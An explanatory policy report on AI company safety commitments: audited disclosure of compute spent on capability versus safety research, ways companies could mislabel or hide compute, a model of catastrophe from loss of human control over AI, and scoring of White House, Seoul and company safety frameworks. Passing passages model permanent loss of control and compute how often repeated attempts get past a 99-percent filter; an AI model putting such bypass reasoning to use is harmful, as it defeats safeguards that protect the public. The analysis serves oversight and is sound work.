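AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Anthropic has already tried automated sorting on a similar problem, measuring how much of its research AI does. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study how each kind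 of task was done, while a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. An auditor would also need to test a sorting system like this, since the company's own model would do the grading.

The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the percentages, the method, the ratios for converting between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute for such projects were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent for one report, but it would approach certainty over half a year of fresh samples. Someone would still have to recognise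 that the project was mislabelled.

Dean and Larsen want a third-party auditor to verify the disclosure, and they want the company to publish it through a channel where false statements are punished. They suggest starting with the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully themselves to be sure they weren't lying.

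The table shows Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example of a company's disclosure, before and after the company moves compute away from capability research. The second column is from the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
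| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, mainly safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, other research gets 4 percent of all compute and about 6 percent of research compute, close to Anthropic's July figure. In the second, it gets more than a third of research compute. Most of the chips taken from capability research go to serving customers, though, so the company loses much less business than one that switched them off.

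### Ways to cheat, and the likely error

Lifland explains that an auditor has to establish both that the compute they can see is being used as the company says and that the company has no other compute. A company can therefore cheat by mislabelling jobs or hiding chips.

A company could mislabel compute by describing a capability experiment as safety research. A subtler method is to run research through what looks like a customer account. The auditor might see a customer using Claude, for example, while the results went to Anthropic's own researchers. Agreements to keep no data would make this harder to catch, because the log would contain no transcript. A company could also hide compute by renting chips under another name, having a partner do the work and share the results, or using another company's AI models for its own research.

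Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and mislabelled capability research, partly because neither requires anyone to lie outright. Once a percentage becomes a target, teams start to describe their work in whatever way helps meet it. Dean and Larsen also list deception by executives and conspiracies that leadership doesn't know about.

They don't think the basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies much more reason to cheat. With further auditing measures, they think the error could be held to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent. But a company that reports using 10 percent for safety might be using only 4 percent. Auditors could therefore probably confirm a large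 cut in capability research well before they could confirm a small increase in safety research.

Auditors can count compute more easily than they can classify its use. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, and adds that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Both involve training and running models, so an auditor can't separate them by the pattern of chip use alone, and has to read the code and ask what the experiment was for.

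### Who should give up the compute

A company that wanted to give more compute to safety would have to take it from capability research or customers. Gan modeled this choice for a single AI company during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at everything that matters for the work. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

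The 5 percent is a share of all compute, or about 9 percent of research compute. Gan's imaginary company therefore already gives safety a somewhat larger share of compute than Anthropic did in July, by Anthropic's strict count.

Capability research speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets. Halving its share cuts the pace at a given moment to about 71 percent and makes the period 4.1 months longer. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month at any moment is:

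hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up each month a dangerous model is in use. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. The stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers both kinds of risk. Half of the learning comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent raises the total rate of learning by only about a fifth.

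A regulator then tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise get during the period. Because a rival might overtake the company, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking the compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but doesn't delay progress. Under the constant allocation that uses the whole budget, customers' share of compute falls from 45 to about 35 percent and safety's share rises from 5 to nearly 15 percent. Taking the compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. In the model, compute taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than the same amount taken from customers. But taking it from research also delays the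 end of the period, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other work.

Whether the compute should come from customers or capability research depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use when the period ends. If they can use all of them, their share jumps to 95 percent, and they lose a lot of services with every month of delay. Each unit of lost services then removes 0.084 of hazard if the compute comes from customers and 0.062 if it comes from capability research, so it should come from customers. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, they lose little from delay, and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. Taking compute from customers removes more hazard per unit of lost services when their share after the period ends is above 63.5 percent. Below that share, capability research should give up compute as well.

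The company should concentrate its extra safety compute near the start, relative to the compute it gives customers. Knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose less from an early cut because the models are weaker and the company has less compute to divide. When the extra compute comes from customers on this schedule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version that starts with lower risk. In both cases total hazard over the period, which determines the probability, falls by nearly half. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

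### How far to trust the model

These numbers depend on guesses, as Gan makes clear. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a regime requiring safety cases could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, and sets the productivity of safety research to match, which makes the research quite effective. Someone who thinks that alignment is much harder, or that the original risk is 2 percent, would get very different results from the same equations.

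Whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research depends less on the level of danger. The threshold stays the same when the starting risk is 25 percent. It shifts in favour of taking compute from capability research when cutting that research causes less delay, when safety knowledge grows mostly without dedicated compute, or when customers feel each further loss more sharply. A larger budget has the same effect, because customers who have already lost a lot of compute value the rest more highly. If the regulator allows customers to lose 34.5 percent of their services, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and capability research is the better source whatever happens to the freed chips.

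Anthropic's own accounts also suggest that the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research rather than from serving customers. In the model, this holds once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan estimates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research should give up the compute even if customers could use every freed chip. Some of that 73 percent may not be capability research, so the conclusion is less certain. Still, the headline case, in which customers give up the compute, may not fit Anthropic, the only company with enough public figures to test it.

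The model has a single company with no aims of its own and a regulator who can see and control how the company uses its chips. In practice, a company would resist, and a regulator would first need something like a verified disclosure. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the modeled period ends, and represents competition only as the 12-month deadline.

Another of Gan's results is relevant to pledges such as OpenAI's 20 percent. In the cases Gan tested, a regulator that fixed a constant share for safety before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as one that chose the share after finding out. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities. This overlap, which makes safety spending hard to measure, changes how much a developer gives up by devoting a given share to safety, so a company or regulator that fixes the share in advance is more likely to get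 it wrong.

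## The 2023 White House commitments, scored

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own terms when they announced how much compute would go to safety. In July 2023, the month of OpenAI's 20 percent promise, both companies also signed a shared list of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In 2025, four researchers compared how these companies had treated the same promises and found public evidence for only about half of what they had promised.

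### The commitments and who signed them

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose commitments were announced on 21 July 2023 (Associated Press, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, PBS, 2023). Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

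The original list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers and faults, which is called red-teaming.
2. Work toward sharing information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and each other.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.
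4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what their models can and can't do, including the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Only the third commitment has the word "invest" in its heading, and it gives no amount. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws and building watermarking tools would also cost money, but a large company could easily afford both. The first, third and sixth commitments come closest to requiring new procedures. Under the first, a company had to red-team every major public release within the commitments' scope for risks involving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and bias. Under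 the third, it had to limit access to model weights to people who needed them for their jobs and run a programme to detect insider threats. Under the sixth, it had to publish a report on each significant new model.

The last two commitments are so broad that companies could satisfy them with almost any action. In the seventh, for example, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children. None of the eight commitments has a deadline.

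The scope also changed between groups. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. A company well behind the leaders could therefore release a new model without testing it. The second group signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which applies to any model more powerful than the company's own best. This version covers companies behind the leaders, but it also lets companies consider each testing area only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case."

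### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the eight commitments too vague to score as written, although Biden had called them "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the official text, and wrote a criterion for each. A company got one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met, and zero if they didn't. Scoring 16 companies took 480 decisions.

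The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and product policies. They then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed on every indicator, and checked the pages it found. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded news reports and leaks, partly for fairness, since each company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI. For Microsoft, they chose its own Phi-4, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

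Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and all four researchers discussed the rest until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. It is decent, but two people awarding half the points at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so the scores involved a good deal of judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. They published the reason for every score, so anyone can dispute individual scores.

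### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic had 80 percent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average score was 53.3 percent in Wang and colleagues' conference paper and 52 percent in the abstract of another version.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' business practices were closer to the commitments. Inflection is an exception, since it signed in July but scored 36.7 percent.

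The scores divide more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Joining the forum earned a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but those two points account for at most a fifth of the gap.

The averages for the eight commitments varied much more:

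| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reporting of weaknesses by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues give a lower average for the security of model weights, 17 percent, and count 11 companies at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets all three points by default in the detailed scores because the researchers don't consider it a frontier model developer. This raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies at zero. The 17 percent figure better describes the companies that have weights to protect, since the average without Palantir is 17.8 percent. Among those companies,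 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three.

Defaults also inflate the 92 percent score for marking AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the half of the companies whose flagship models didn't produce audio or images. Of the 256 points awarded across the study, 36 were defaults of either kind. Without those cases, the overall average is 49.5 percent, and Inflection's score falls from 37 to 27 percent. Every company also got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, though joining took little effort.

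### One indicator in detail

One of the three indicators on weight security concerns insider threats. The companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program" as good as the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers give a company the point if it has such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got the point because its published safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Meta had written that it intended to set up insider threat detection, but got zero because it offered no evidence that it had done so. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce provide related security services to customers, but they also got zero because they hadn't clearly disclosed using those services to protect their own models. The researchers found no evidence of insider threat detection at OpenAI.

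A company that sold insider threat detection probably had some of its own. But it might not have covered the staff who work with model weights, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. The point Anthropic scored shows only that it had a programme, not whether the programme would catch anyone.

### Whether silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues' method gives a company that fulfilled a commitment but disclosed nothing the same score as one that did nothing. They acknowledge this, and say that the companies promised to publish evidence only in the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A company may also have good reasons for silence, since details of how it guards its model weights could help a thief, and it may not be free to disclose what it has told a government.

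In reply, they argue that these were high-profile public promises, that one stated aim was to earn public trust, and that the companies had said they supported transparency. They also think companies could reveal more without weakening security. Each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was possible.

The sixth commitment explicitly required companies to publish information, as did the first, under which they promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. On the ten of 30 indicators that cover these two commitments, not publishing is therefore a failure, at least for models within the commitments' scope. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations that dealt with severe dangers such as biological weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial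 tests. These gaps are stronger evidence against the companies than the 17 percent score on weight security, where a company may have received a zero only because it kept its security measures private.

A company could still disclose that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how it works. The scores of zero on weight security are therefore a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but poor evidence that their weights were easy to steal.

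In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information, letting outsiders report weaknesses, and publishing reports. This largely agrees with their own results. The companies had a strong incentive to mention good work they hadn't yet published, though their answers were brief.

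### Budgets, quality and cause

None of the 30 indicators required a company to disclose how much it spent. The closest one required a company to show that it gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or authority. Google and Inflection got that point. Inflection earned it because its safety team had the authority to block malicious users, so the score didn't depend on the team's budget.

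The scores are a poor measure of the resources companies committed, as OpenAI's high score shows. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The scoring period includes May 2024, when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after repeatedly refusing it compute. The researchers excluded news reports, so accounts of those refusals could not affect the score.

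The points are also a crude measure of quality. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but got no points for red-teaming, because it hadn't published enough about what they covered. IBM hired an outside firm to test its models but failed the external red-teaming indicator for a similar reason. Cohere passed that indicator by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Meta got the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. A panel of experts, such as the one behind the AI Safety Index, can weigh these details against each other, though its grades are more subjective.

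It is even harder to know whether the commitments changed anything, because some of the evidence predates them. Meta's two points for helping with society's greatest challenges are based on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on one from 2019. There is no baseline score for what the companies had published before July 2023, so a high score may mean only that the White House asked a company to promise what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each part of a commitment six months after making it, which would help show what was new.

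Some companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, but these can be generous. Meta counted its public model documentation as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce took credit for a reward programme that, as far as the researchers could tell, didn't cover its AI systems. Wang and colleagues prefer Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment next to what the company has done about it. This makes the claims easier to check, though Anthropic still chooses what to include.

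### After the change of administration

The Biden administration presented the commitments as temporary. In September 2023 the White House called them "an important bridge to government action," and in October Biden signed an executive order on AI that built on them. People interviewed for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defended the commitments similarly, saying that companies could start at once and that policymakers could see how a rule might work before writing it into law.

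President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody cancelled the commitments. Under the terms of the commitments, the companies intend to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that European or Californian law has already replaced parts of its promise, or that all eight commitments still apply because Congress has passed nothing similar.

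The question has mattered little in practice, because the White House never created a way to monitor the commitments, even under Biden. The official texts are now on an archived government website.

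## The 2024 Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, with sixteen companies signed up. The commitments were more demanding than the first White House commitments, made ten months earlier, and unlike them had a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Twelve of the eventual twenty signatories have published one. All twenty also promised "sufficient resources" for the work, but none appears to have specified an amount.

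### What the companies signed

The UK government named the first sixteen signatories to the Seoul commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

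The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy. The companies undertook to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate," before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close their models come.
3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to stay within the thresholds.
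4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy it at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do these four things.
6. Carry out the first five duties, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so."
7. Tell the public how they are doing this, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their own governments.
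8. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all," in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The companies also reaffirmed eight existing practices, which match the White House list almost item by item. The biggest additions to that list are the thresholds and the promise to stop. Under the White House commitments, a company had to test its models but did not have to act on the results.

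The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. No outside body is responsible for checking whether companies keep the commitments.

### How a safety framework works

The if-then rules in a safety framework start from a threat, a plausible way a model could contribute to a disaster. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks and finds that the most common threats are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

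The company then works out the capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the threat to become real. For biology, companies have largely converged on one threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model crosses it when its help meaningfully cuts the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled person needs to create a biological threat. The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough, since the person would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

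Nobody can safely test such a threat directly, so companies use substitutes, such as exam questions on laboratory work or trials that compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses to answer or lacks the right tools looks less capable than it would be if a determined attacker used it.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply the matching safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others, such as filters and account monitoring, limit what users can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind pairs its main thresholds with recommended security levels from the research organisation RAND, and reserves the strictest for models that could automate AI research. Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good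 enough for the company to go ahead.

### From a test result to a release

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still the latest in June 2026, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Because the comparison year is fixed, OpenAI can't exempt a new model by arguing that last year's chatbots already gave similar help.

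In an invented example, a new OpenAI model scores 80 percent on an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting, well above the average for trained biologists. OpenAI's staff put the result in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can decide that the model has reached the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as red-teaming by experts. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from particular test results to OpenAI's thresholds, so the score alone doesn't settle the question.

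If the group decides that the model has reached High, the staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers each route to severe harm they have identified, the safeguards against it, how well those safeguards worked in tests, and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants its safeguards to detect misuse, restrict some abilities to vetted users, and resist attempts to bypass them.

The framework doesn't require a specific success rate for these safeguards. A single rate would be hard to interpret because the risk also depends on how many times someone can try. If a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). If OpenAI closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent, unless the person opens another account.

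OpenAI's rules bar it from deploying a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The advisory group recommends whether the safeguards meet that standard, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leadership can also decide without the group, although the board can reverse its decision. Deployment therefore depends on a series of judgements by OpenAI's own staff and directors after the test score, and two reasonable groups could decide differently about the same model.

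xAI took almost the opposite approach. It set numerical limits for its tests of chemical and biological risks and of loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute found that it had not linked them to particular safeguards or said who decides on a release.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI adopted one later that year, both before the Seoul commitments. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit, which was the Seoul deadline. xAI had only a draft that month and finished its framework in August. All twelve frameworks, counting xAI's draft, were out by the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison.

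According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no safety framework by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the original announcement that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

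Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give regulators a framework.

The companies that published safety frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 with a longer one that also covers loss of control.

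### What the frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison makes it possible to check the published frameworks against several of the Seoul duties.

| Seoul duty | What METR looked for | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | How often the company tests | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Set thresholds | Capability thresholds | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Apply safeguards | Protection of model weights | Naver |
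| Don't deploy, in the extreme | Conditions for halting deployment | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Don't develop, in the extreme | Conditions for halting development | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

A company without capability thresholds hasn't necessarily broken its promise, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other measures, such as estimates of risk. The gaps in the last two rows are harder to excuse. Every signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't control, but six of the twelve companies' frameworks omit the promise about development, the one about deployment, or both.

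METR recorded whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at the nonprofit SaferAI, also scored how thorough and firm it was. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider." The four groups of criteria count equally towards the overall score:

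| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
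| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

These low scores are measured against a standard from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so it is fairer to compare the frameworks with the best that companies have already written. A framework that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Companies outside the five leading developers wrote the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because a company with weaker models can promise more without having to act on it soon.

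The ranking depends on choices that others might make differently. If governance were left out of the score, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33 percent to 29 percent. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Academics have proposed other standards. One is a rubric by Alaga and colleagues that grades seven criteria from A to F, but they had not applied it to the companies. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced.

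One finding is that no company has defined the risk it will accept by both size and probability, the two things that determine the "expected impact" in the Asilomar principles. OpenAI comes closest on size. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. OpenAI could therefore call either a 1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance of losing $200 billion "sufficiently minimized," though the expected loss is $2 billion in the first case and $20 million in the second.

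### The resource clause

The sixth Seoul duty has three parts: roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Most companies have done something about the first two.

| Company | Who has responsibility under the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer, with the final decision left to the chief executive |
| Meta (2026 version) | A Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer |
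| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group advises, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees |
| G42 | A governance board of four senior officers |
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority |
| Cohere | The Chief Scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee |
| Amazon | Senior executives, who receive reports of any threshold crossed |
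| Nvidia | Risk management teams, without defined roles |
| Magic | An internal team that runs the tests |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function," not named |
| xAI | Nobody specified |

Resources get much less attention. No company appears to have written a budget, a headcount or a share of compute into its framework. Anthropic and Meta come closest. Anthropic's officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources." Meta's Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough human, financial and computational resources to do state-of-the-art work. Meta's wording is close to that of the EU's code of practice, which Meta declined to sign.

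These provisions are better than not addressing funding at all, since they make a particular person responsible for finding the money. But "sufficient" is as vague as "commensurate" in the Asilomar principles. OpenAI signed the clause in the same month it closed its Superalignment team, whose leader had complained of a shortage of compute.

The Seoul clause should be easier to make precise than the Asilomar wording, because it only requires enough resources for a defined list of tasks. Suppose a company promises to test its models for four threats every three months, and testing for each threat takes four people six weeks. That comes to 384 person-weeks a year, or eight to nine full-time testers. If the company employs only four, it can't keep its promise. A company could publish a calculation like this without revealing anything about its models.

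*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists information that should be shared about a frontier training run, including which groups will test the model, what resources and support they will have, and how many weeks or months they will get. Time matters as much as budget because a well-funded team can still fail if the company gives it only a few days before a launch.

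### Why companies want flexible frameworks

The companies mainly argue that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words rather than numbers, arguing that such thresholds "offer important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. Cohere left out AI systems that copy themselves or act on their own because it considers research on those dangers too immature. When the Seoul commitments came out, OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised their emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science." A company that sets a threshold too early may spend its effort on a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

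Companies also worry about competitors. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several frameworks therefore measure risk relative to what rivals have released. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not.

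Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can help a company learn, but they object that outsiders can't tell learning from backsliding unless the company explains its changes, which the Seoul text also requires. They found little explanation at Google DeepMind or xAI. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x," from the rates of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates."

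In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI set specific capability thresholds and promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. In July, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. In the August version, xAI removed the specific thresholds and changed the promise to "we may notify." The draft thresholds may have been badly chosen, but a company most needs to explain removing thresholds when its own model has exceeded them.

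The argument that the science is immature is fairly convincing for thresholds but much less so for governance and resources. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and appointing them doesn't require a breakthrough in AI research. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies also had the most to gain from copying each other in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and a company that combined the best provisions would score 75 percent.

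Outside audits could let companies keep flexible rules while giving the public some assurance that the rules are followed. G42 promises an outside audit every year. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework promised a review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

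## Anthropic's promise to pause and its revision

In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a much narrower one that depends on what its competitors do. It also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders have reviewed.

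### The promise from 2023 to 2025

The first version matched each level of model capability to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept this commitment.

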